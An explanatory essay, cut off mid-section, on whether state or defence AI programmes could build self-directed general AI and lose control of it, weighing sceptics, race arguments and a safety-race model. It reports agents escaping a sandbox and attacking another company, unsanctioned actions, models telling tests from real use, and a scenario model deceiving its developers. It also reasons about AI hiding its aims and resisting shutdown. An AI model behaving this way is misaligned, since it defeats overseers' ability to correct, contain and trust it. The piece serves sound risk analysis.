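# Could government or defence research programmes produce dangerous self-directed general AI?

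## What would have to happen, and what counts as a government programme

Governments have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, much of it through their armed forces. For most of that time the research produced systems that did one job, such as recognising an object in a photograph or planning a supply route. In recent years private companies have trained AI models with a much wider range. A single model can write a report, program a computer and answer questions about chemistry. Many researchers expect later models to match people at most intellectual work, and some of them fear that such a system could come to pursue aims nobody gave it and escape attempts to correct it. Writers disagree about whether this could happen in a government or military programme. Some hold that these programmes cannot or will not build such a system. Others expect states to race to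 build one and lose control of it, and others regard companies as the likelier source.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human, unlike a system built for a single task. People use the term loosely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis of how AI might escape human control, lists several uses and adds that sometimes the term just means "the big AI thing".

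Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be able to pursue goals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this definition leaves out autonomous agency, so a system might meet it without ever starting anything itself. In 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, took AGI to mean a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A definition of general ability that includes having goals settles half of the question, whether the AI would be self-directed, before anyone has looked at the evidence. It is safer to treat ability and goals as separate questions.

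Superintelligence is a higher level of ability, at which an AI system is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The danger does not depend on reaching that level. Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

Since the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, official use in the United States. On 29 September President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. A program that predicts when an army truck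 will need repair therefore counts as Super Intelligence, so the label is not evidence of what a system can do. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, although it gave officials until late November to draft a new legal definition for Congress. The Pentagon now has a Super Intelligence Office, according to a Russian regional news report, 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that Trump also wants the financial regulator to make the term compulsory.

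An agent is an AI model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can take many actions in sequence towards a goal. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goal a system pursues and the one its developers intended. A misaligned system can work well while pursuing the wrong goal, which distinguishes it from an ordinary malfunction, such as a drone with the right goal crashing because its camera is broken.

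Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, confine or shut down an AI system, but definitions differ widely on how serious the failure must be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the term for cases in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same wording in planning emergency responses. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), however, a chatbot that gets round a guardrail would technically qualify. The paper also quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and describes a three-level scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In a "deviation", the harm stays below national importance. In "bounded" loss of control, the damage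 is severe and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, as might happen if a system wrecked a country's communications without taking command of anything.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Military writing uses "autonomy" for two different things, and the JASON scientists complained that the phrase "autonomous weapons" could add to public confusion about which is meant.

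Delegated autonomy means that a machine can carry out a task people have set without step-by-step direction. For example, a ship's missile defence system detects an incoming object by radar and compares its speed and path with criteria that engineers and officers chose in advance. In automatic mode, it fires without human approval. The system selects the target and when to fire, but people decide whether it should defend the ship. Such a system can kill the wrong people if a friendly aircraft meets the criteria, which is a serious engineering and legal problem, but a faster computer would only make it do the same job more quickly.

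A self-directed system pursues aims that its operators did not set or would not endorse. An agent that acts outside its assigned task is a small-scale example. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on such incidents in May 2026: unsanctioned writes to a store of software packages, and communication between runs. These incidents are weak evidence of any lasting aim, because an agent may leave its task when it finds an unapproved short cut to the goal its operators set. Even then, the agent has found a method that nobody chose for it, which a missile defence system cannot do.

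One machine can have both kinds of autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main accounts of how control might fail, including one by Aguirre, who sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A missile defence system has a lot of autonomy but almost no generality. A general agent with the same freedom of action has many more ways to reach its goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid.

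A system does not need to be conscious to plan or to resist being switched off. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and a set of video games, passes this test, but a thermostat does not. One can predict that MuZero will defend its king without knowing whether it feels anything. Similarly, if switching a system off would prevent the result it is working towards, a plan that keeps it running serves its objective better, and this requires no fear of death. To form such a plan, the system needs a model of the world broad enough to include its operators and the off switch. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, could plan very well, but its model covered only the game.

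### Three routes to a government source

The most direct route is for a state to build the system in its own laboratories, with its own staff and computing power. The United States has at least one federal AI programme, the Genesis Mission, that might develop in this direction. In the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump justified the programme by citing "a race for global technology dominance". But starting an AI programme is much easier than training a general system, and only training such a system would count.

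A state could instead direct private laboratories or take them over. Writers use the term "state project" for this and for work in government laboratories, meaning any programme to build AGI that a government runs or directs. Direction would mean that officials decide what the laboratories train, who may work on it and when to stop. American policy in 2026 falls well short of this, since it supervises companies lightly and leaves them to decide what to build. A presidential order from June, in the Federal Register (2026), refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector". The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on the day of the renaming order is voluntary, as Arnold & Porter stress, and leaves the companies to run their own controls and bring in outside auditors. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December,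 the companies have since met government representatives and promised to have internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year.

The remaining route is to buy a private model and adapt it. Civilian agencies already buy private models. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that America.gov, the federal information portal that opened in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

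When a government buys a model from a company, it is harder to say which of them is the source of any danger. If the model pursues the wrong goals, the fault may come from the company's training, but the agency chose the data, tools and permissions. A reasonable test is whether the state's own changes affected the outcome. Further training on secret data could affect it, as could removing safeguards or connecting the model to weapons when the company would never have done so. An agency that uses a largely unmodified chatbot to explain passport renewals is only a customer. It also seems wrong to count every system that benefited from public funding, since a research grant from decades ago would then make nearly all AI a government product.

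### The chain of conditions

For a government programme to bring about the outcome in question, five things have to hold together:

1. It is possible to build a general system.
2. A state programme is where people build it or adapt it.
3. The system comes to pursue aims of its own.
4. People fail to correct it.
5. The harm is grave.

The chain needs a deadline, because almost anything becomes more likely over a longer period, and a definition of "grave". Apollo Research's "bounded" loss of control is a sensible minimum. Carlsmith uses two thresholds, the lower being more than a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) and the higher being the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. A system could easily reach the lower threshold without reaching the higher one.

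Aims and correction are separate conditions because a system with bad aims is harmless if people notice and switch it off in time. They are also connected, because a capable planner whose objective conflicts with that of its operators has a reason to hide the conflict and gather resources, both of which help with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts such a planner with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not act to prevent the cleanup. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release a less dependable safeguard.

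The probabilities in this example are illustrations, not estimates. If each of the five conditions has a probability of 50%, the chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Two people can therefore both give every condition at least a 50% chance and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

The multiplication works only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. The figure for "people fail to correct it" must be the chance of failure in a world where a state has already built a general system and the system has already acquired aims of its own. Work in such a world may well be rushed and secret. Suppose, again only for illustration, that correction would fail in 20% of all imaginable cases, but in 60% of the cases where the first three conditions hold. With the other four conditions at 50% each, the combined probability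 is 3.75%. Using the 20% figure would wrongly give 1.25%.

Carlsmith's own argument has this form, with six premises about AI in general and no special role for states. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he put the overall probability above 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, so the numbers are more useful as a record of which premises he doubted than as a forecast.

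He also lists ways the method can mislead. People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. They are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the total probability. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. The conclusion can also come true without one of the steps. For example, a military system that is not general might do grave harm, and the estimate would not include that risk.

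### Where the three views part

People who think defence research will not produce such a system mainly doubt the second condition. They may think AGI is possible but doubt that a defence agency would be the one to build it. Some also doubt the third condition, because they think armed forces want machines with delegated autonomy and have no use for a weapon that sets its own goals.

People who fear a race between states argue that rivalry makes several of these conditions more likely at once. It gives governments a motive to start a state project or take over private laboratories, leaves less time to check what the system pursues, and gives governments more to lose by switching off a system that seems to be winning. If this is right, treating the conditions as independent will underestimate the overall risk.

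People who think companies are the more likely source can accept every link in the chain except the second. If, for illustration, the state programme is given a 10% probability and each of the other links 50%, the chain for governments comes to 0.6%. Putting companies in the second link, at 90%, raises the result to 5.6%. A low figure for governments therefore doesn't mean that the risk from AI as a whole is low. The figure also depends on private laboratories staying private. If a government took them over shortly before they succeeded, companies would have done most of the work, but the system would still come out of a state project.

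## The case that defence research will not produce it

In January 2017 JASON, the scientific panel that advises the Pentagon, gave one of the clearest official statements of this view in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Pentagon's research and engineering office paid for the study because it wanted advice on where to invest. JASON's advice is not binding. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood, who first reported the study for the Federation of American Scientists, described such reports as a "reality check" for officials.

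### What JASON argued

JASON treated AI as a collection of research fields, including computer vision, language processing, robotics and planning, and AGI as one small area within it, with few researchers and little money. In JASON's view, public fears about AI were fears about AGI, but the fast progress was in other parts of AI. Engineers had learned to train neural networks to give the right output for a given input, which was enough to label a photograph or choose a move in Go, but JASON saw no general understanding in this. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes its finding that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

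The panel applied the same reasoning to weapons. It granted that many of them have some autonomy, such as the X-47B, an uncrewed bomber, and ACTUV, an uncrewed DARPA vessel that tracks submarines. But it held that such systems are "not even a small step" towards the ability to set independent goals, because their autonomy is only delegated. On this account, better sonar would help ACTUV find submarines but would not bring it closer to setting its own goals.

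JASON also thought AGI was at most a small part of what AI could offer defence. It recommended a modest portfolio of AGI research and much more support for AI that helps people do their jobs better, as well as labelled military data and shared computing hardware for researchers. But the panel wrote that if the field ever advanced significantly, its importance to defence would be self-evident. The low priority therefore reflected the panel's judgement of the state of the science much more than any belief that armed forces would not want AGI.

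That judgement was ordinary for its time. In October 2016, a White House report said general AI was at least decades away, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry. But a 2017 Harvard study called an existential threat from general AI "speculative but plausible", The Washington Times reported that year.

JASON heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and none covered systems that the Pentagon was developing, so it could not rule out a secret AGI programme. Such a programme would have had to be far ahead of everyone publishing in the field, which seems unlikely for 2017, but the report contains no evidence about this.

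### An unsolved scientific problem

Governments can speed up a project when engineers know roughly what to build. The Manhattan Project began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission, so the US Army could spend its money on producing uranium and plutonium and designing a bomb. Sceptics argue that nobody has made a comparable discovery about general intelligence, and that a bigger budget cannot guarantee one. They expect a crash programme to pay for many computers and experiments with existing methods, then stall at the limits of those methods. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s is a natural precedent.

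Some people think AGI cannot be built. Andrew Owen Martin, a technical analyst and secretary of a British society for AI research, told Motherboard in 2017 that AGI was as misguided an idea as a tunnel to the moon. He argued that the interesting parts of human experience are too poorly defined for either of the main AI methods to describe. Language models have since weakened this argument. A language model can write a good letter of condolence, even though nobody can define one, because it learned from examples.

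A more common claim now is that language models are the wrong starting point. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that a system trained to predict text does not gain a reliable model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. He thinks human-level intelligence will need a different design, which he is trying to build. The computer scientist Cal Newport also argues, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the reply that models will soon program better versions of themselves, saying that futurists have made similar claims since the 1960s.

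A prediction's age is a weak argument against it. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* provides better evidence. It concludes that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. However, the essay rests on two case studies, and developers are still improving the agents it describes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best-known sceptics, but they only partly belong in this group. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They also doubt that AGI is one last step away. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early meeting on AI, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months, and after each advance since then, researchers have found that more work remained.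 But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that everything that happens after a capability exists will be slow. A September 2025 article in the newsletter of the same name restates this, arguing that even an AI that improved its own design would run into limits outside itself, such as having to wait for the results of a drug trial. This is a reason to expect a powerful system to change the world gradually, but it gives much less support to the claim that the Pentagon could never obtain one.

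Another problem with JASON's version of the argument is that the panel was judging the methods of 2016. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes the transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017, as a major breakthrough. OpenAI used it for its first GPT language model in 2018. As late as 2021, *AI in Context*, from the official US commission on AI and national security (NSCAI), still said that AI had shown only "narrow and deep competencies". Then companies trained much larger transformers on much more text, and single models began to handle translation, programming and legal questions. This breadth came from the busy part of AI that JASON had contrasted with the small AGI field, and it did not depend on that field growing.

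JASON may still be right about independent goals, because a model can have very broad abilities and still do only what people ask of it. But its 2017 report is no longer evidence that general ability is far off, and its sharp distinction between AI and AGI now looks less useful. Legislators and security experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the risks emerge as systems become more capable and do not depend on a single technological milestone.

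If the science is unsolved, as the sceptics argue, it is unsolved for companies too, so their argument is not a reason to expect governments in particular to fail. And if a company did solve it, a state could copy the method or buy the product.

### What an army would accept

Commanders and nearby friendly troops need to know what a weapon will do, so officials write requirements, testers check the product against them, and the service can refuse anything that fails. A machine that pursued its own aims would be a bad product by these standards, so contractors who want to sell their products have good reason not to build one. If this is right, the armed forces do not need a special policy against runaway AI, because their ordinary insistence on equipment that works will keep it out.

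JASON complained that AI researchers had not systematically addressed what engineers call the "ilities": reliability, ease of maintenance, ease of debugging and room for later upgrades, as well as how easily a system breaks and how easily an enemy can attack it. Debugging, for example, is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software. When ordinary software sends a truck to the wrong depot, a programmer can trace the error to a line of code and rewrite it. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, none of which alone represents "wrong depot". Engineers can train the network further and see whether the error stops, but they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the cause or created a different fault.

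JASON called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate" and doubted that existing ways of verifying software would work on them. It saw this as a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone must be accountable for mistakes. Armed forces also have simpler options than a machine with good judgement. For example, an undersea drone that can contact its operators from time to time can manage with simpler autonomy, according to a 2016 Pentagon advisory report cited by the Federation of American Scientists.

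Narayanan and Kapoor find similar caution in civilian life. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A major reason is that simple models are easier to check. They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe for people on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call this obstacle the "capability-reliability gap", and in February 2026 they published a paper on how to measure it in AI agents. They expect that any system will have to perform well on unimportant work before people trust it with consequential decisions, and they think one that took its orders too literally would fail at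 that stage.

They think people can control an AI system without first making sure it has the right aims. Most of the methods come from older branches of engineering. Operators can limit a program's access to the files and tools its task requires, and can install automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies similar thinking to society as a whole. They prefer many separate defences to trying to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, which depends on a single chokepoint.

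The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects much faster change, rejects the claim that this kind of control is enough. That claim depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that no AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are wrong, the access limits and cut-offs would have to contain a system that is better at finding gaps in them than their designers are.

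Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Applying their conclusions to weapons therefore extends them, and part of the reasoning does not apply well there. They argue that markets and regulators punish carelessness. The self-driving company Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a secret weapons programme has no ordinary customers to lose, and the public may never hear about its failures.

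A more basic difficulty is that buyers can demand reliability and still not get it. In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Hospitals want dependable equipment as much as armies do, and they can at least check a prediction against what happens to the patient, whereas an army can't stage a war to test a system. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, also found that people underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems are. Officials who make that mistake may not know which requirements to write.

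Acceptance tests also come too late to prevent harm that a model does before delivery, and a model may run in a laboratory for months before any customer receives it. In late July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. A student wrote the worm to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it overwhelm about a tenth of its machines. The commentary takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex technologies produce accidents even when people manage them flawlessly. Its author is fairly hopeful because the worm led to the first computer emergency response team, though he adds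 that building a wider network of such teams took more than 15 years. Perrow's idea counts against the argument from military requirements, because if flawless management cannot prevent some accidents, a strict purchasing standard cannot prevent them either.

### Slow purchases and narrow projects

The remaining argument is that military bureaucracies buy AI for particular jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) lists research on intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, information operations, command and control, and several kinds of vehicle. An office that wants to predict when truck engines will fail writes a specification for that and pays a contractor to meet it. It has no reason to pay extra for a system that can also plan a cyber operation. A general system would need a sponsor willing to fund all these abilities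 together for many years, without being able to specify in advance exactly what the product would do.

The process is also slow, even for modest products. CNA named the Pentagon's acquisition system as an obstacle to adopting autonomous machines, along with a disconnect between the people who design them and the people who plan how to use them. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon was placed to build or acquire, test and sustain AI at scale, and what it would have to do if it fell short. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the civilian example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not replacing it. An organisation that struggles to adopt existing technology seems unlikely to invent AGI.

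This reasoning was sound when narrow jobs called for narrow software, but a language model bought for one job comes with all its other abilities. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* reports that the Pentagon is integrating generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, across its organisation. Suppose a supply unit buys a model to summarise maintenance records. The same model may be able to write software and translate foreign documents, and it could carry out long sequences of actions if connected to the right tools. The contract limits how staff use the model but doesn't remove its other abilities. If fifty offices each buy a tool for their own narrow purpose, they may end up with fifty copies of the same general system, and each office will have assessed only the abilities it uses.

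Slow procurement is a good reason to doubt that a defence agency will invent a general system, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will adapt one, since a company will already have done the slow and uncertain part. The Mack Institute report's findings on how the Pentagon should spend its money already refer to internal development and fine-tuning (training an existing model further for an organisation's own purposes).

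## The case that a race between states would build it and lose control

Governments may abandon slow purchasing rules in an emergency. In early 2020 many American officials played down Covid-19, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), expects the US government to respond to AI in much the same way.

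### Why a government might take charge

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thinks scientists, executives and officials will gradually come to agree that AGI is close, as physicists once came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible. A shock could then push the government to act. For example, an AI might hack critical systems by itself, or investigators might find Chinese spies in American laboratories. Aschenbrenner accepts that the government will be late and clumsy, but points out that it was late and clumsy with the bomb too. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first research funding and received only $6,000.

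He thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with the AI laboratories and cloud companies than to have the army employ AI researchers directly. The relationship would be like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. With officials directing the work, this would be a state project, even if private companies still paid the staff.

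Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also favours it. He argues that companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also thinks the government would be better placed to make hard decisions about safety. In his example, tests give unclear results about the newest system's safety, and officials consider delaying the next training run by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle this well. The situation is close to what opponents of a race fear most.

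Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AGI arriving soon, and Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind this needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner now runs an AI investment fund, so he has a financial interest in the subject. At the end of 2026, the period he named has only just begun. The United States has started the Genesis Mission, but the leading laboratories remain separate private companies.

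Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for a similar project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the relationship between the two countries. The commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) opens with a letter, dated 19 November, that presents its annual report to congressional leaders. MeriTalk reported that the first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

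The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with them. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, which suppliers must fill before any others. It did not set out a specific investment plan. The commission's definition of AGI, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, requires a system to match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and to outdo the sharpest human minds. That is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense.

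The commission can only advise. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed a month later that its proposal had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to build one particular system. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

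A US president who wanted a government AGI project might not need many new powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Read literally, the Act might allow a president to reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a leading model. Experts disagree about whether a president could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

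### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a military advantage so decisive that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes these things has strong reasons not to race, because racing would risk a war between great powers, loss of control of the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

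Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name a slightly different set of risks: war, loss of control, and the United States losing the race. At most one state can win, and a state that starts a race may create the competitor it feared. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is in such a race. But if Washington acts as though the story is true, Beijing may feel it has to compete.

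A race could lead to war in several ways. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because a state cannot assess its rival's AI as easily as it can count missiles. Both sides might therefore enter a conflict expecting to win. A state might also fear that superintelligence would let its rival find its nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its deterrent could be quicker to attack.

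Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could avoid this danger only under one of three conditions:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to race against them.
- It keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can watch the construction of data centres, the use of electricity and the movements of researchers.
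- Its rivals expect to win and therefore see no reason to attack. In that case the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying does not resolve the race either, because the state loses its lead if rivals can steal its research, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that when a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start with secret cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. If they are right, sabotage would make any state less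 likely to finish a dangerous system.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that sabotage would happen or work. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. Many leaders would also regard superintelligence as science fiction. A government might still take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

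The remaining danger in both papers is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that if AI would give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control becomes both more likely and more serious. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have time to copy each advance or to intervene before anyone gained such an advantage. A decisive lead therefore suggests a sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI systems had begun to improve their own design. Researchers would have the least time during such a jump to check whether their methods of control still worked. A system that could defeat every army in the world would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.

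Rivalry would make this worse, according to Rendall and colleagues, by taking time and money away from safety research and by encouraging secrecy. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several groups can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. If, for example, five states each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system to be safe, the chance that at least one would make the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. There may be more than five such groups, since a 2020 survey that the paper cites found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns.

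Katzke and Futerman think that even a system that stayed under control could destroy the democracy that built it. Whoever commanded it would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country and foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This is a different danger from a system with its own aims, but it weakens the argument that democracies must race to protect themselves from dictators.

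Governments that understood all of these dangers would probably not race, so *The Manhattan Trap* is better as a warning than as a forecast. The greatest risk comes from leaders who believe superintelligence would bring a military advantage but do not take the problem of control seriously. Rendall and colleagues think this describes the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. But they also note that it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

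### The scenario "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how rivalry could affect a single decision. The scenario is a detailed story about invented companies and AI models, written to make its authors' expectations concrete. It can show that a sequence of events makes sense, but it is not evidence that those events will happen.

In the story, China brings its AI research together under state direction and steals a model from OpenBrain, the leading American company. The US government responds by tightening security at OpenBrain and working more closely with it. By then AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. Its staff then find signs that their newest model has been deceiving them, and the news leaks. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using the model.

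The story has two endings. In one, the committee worries that China is only months behind and carries on after some superficial fixes. The model designs a successor that shares its aims. Officials give the successor more and more influence over the economy and the armed forces because they think China will do the same with its own AI, and it eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee goes back to older models whose reasoning people can follow, and humans stay in control, although a small group holds a great deal of power. Officials sit on the committee in both versions, so state involvement alone does not cause the failure. In the first ending, they have the authority to stop but decide against it because they fear China will catch up.

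The same group now wants to slow the whole field. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group does not believe that people can prevent it altogether, but thinks a delay would give the world time to prepare.

### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to show how rivalry alone can lead careful competitors to take large risks. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or national programmes, each try to build the first powerful AI.

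Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is a success with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

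Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a lead of d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it has to consider what its rival will do:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival has to make up the whole of d by cutting precautions, so its own safety must be just below s − d.
2. If the rival overtakes, its expected value is therefore about s − d.
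3. If the rival holds back, the leader wins. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e, so the rival's expected value is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety at d/e without giving its rival a reason to overtake. Going any lower would add risk for no benefit. If d/e is greater than 1, the leader can choose total safety. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

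| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Under maximum enmity, the leader cannot simply choose to be careful. If it set its safety level at 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.3. The rival would accept the 70% risk of disaster because it sees no value in the leader's success. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its safety level to 0.2. The rival could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

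Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. They assumed that capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more and that a team gains relatively less by cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

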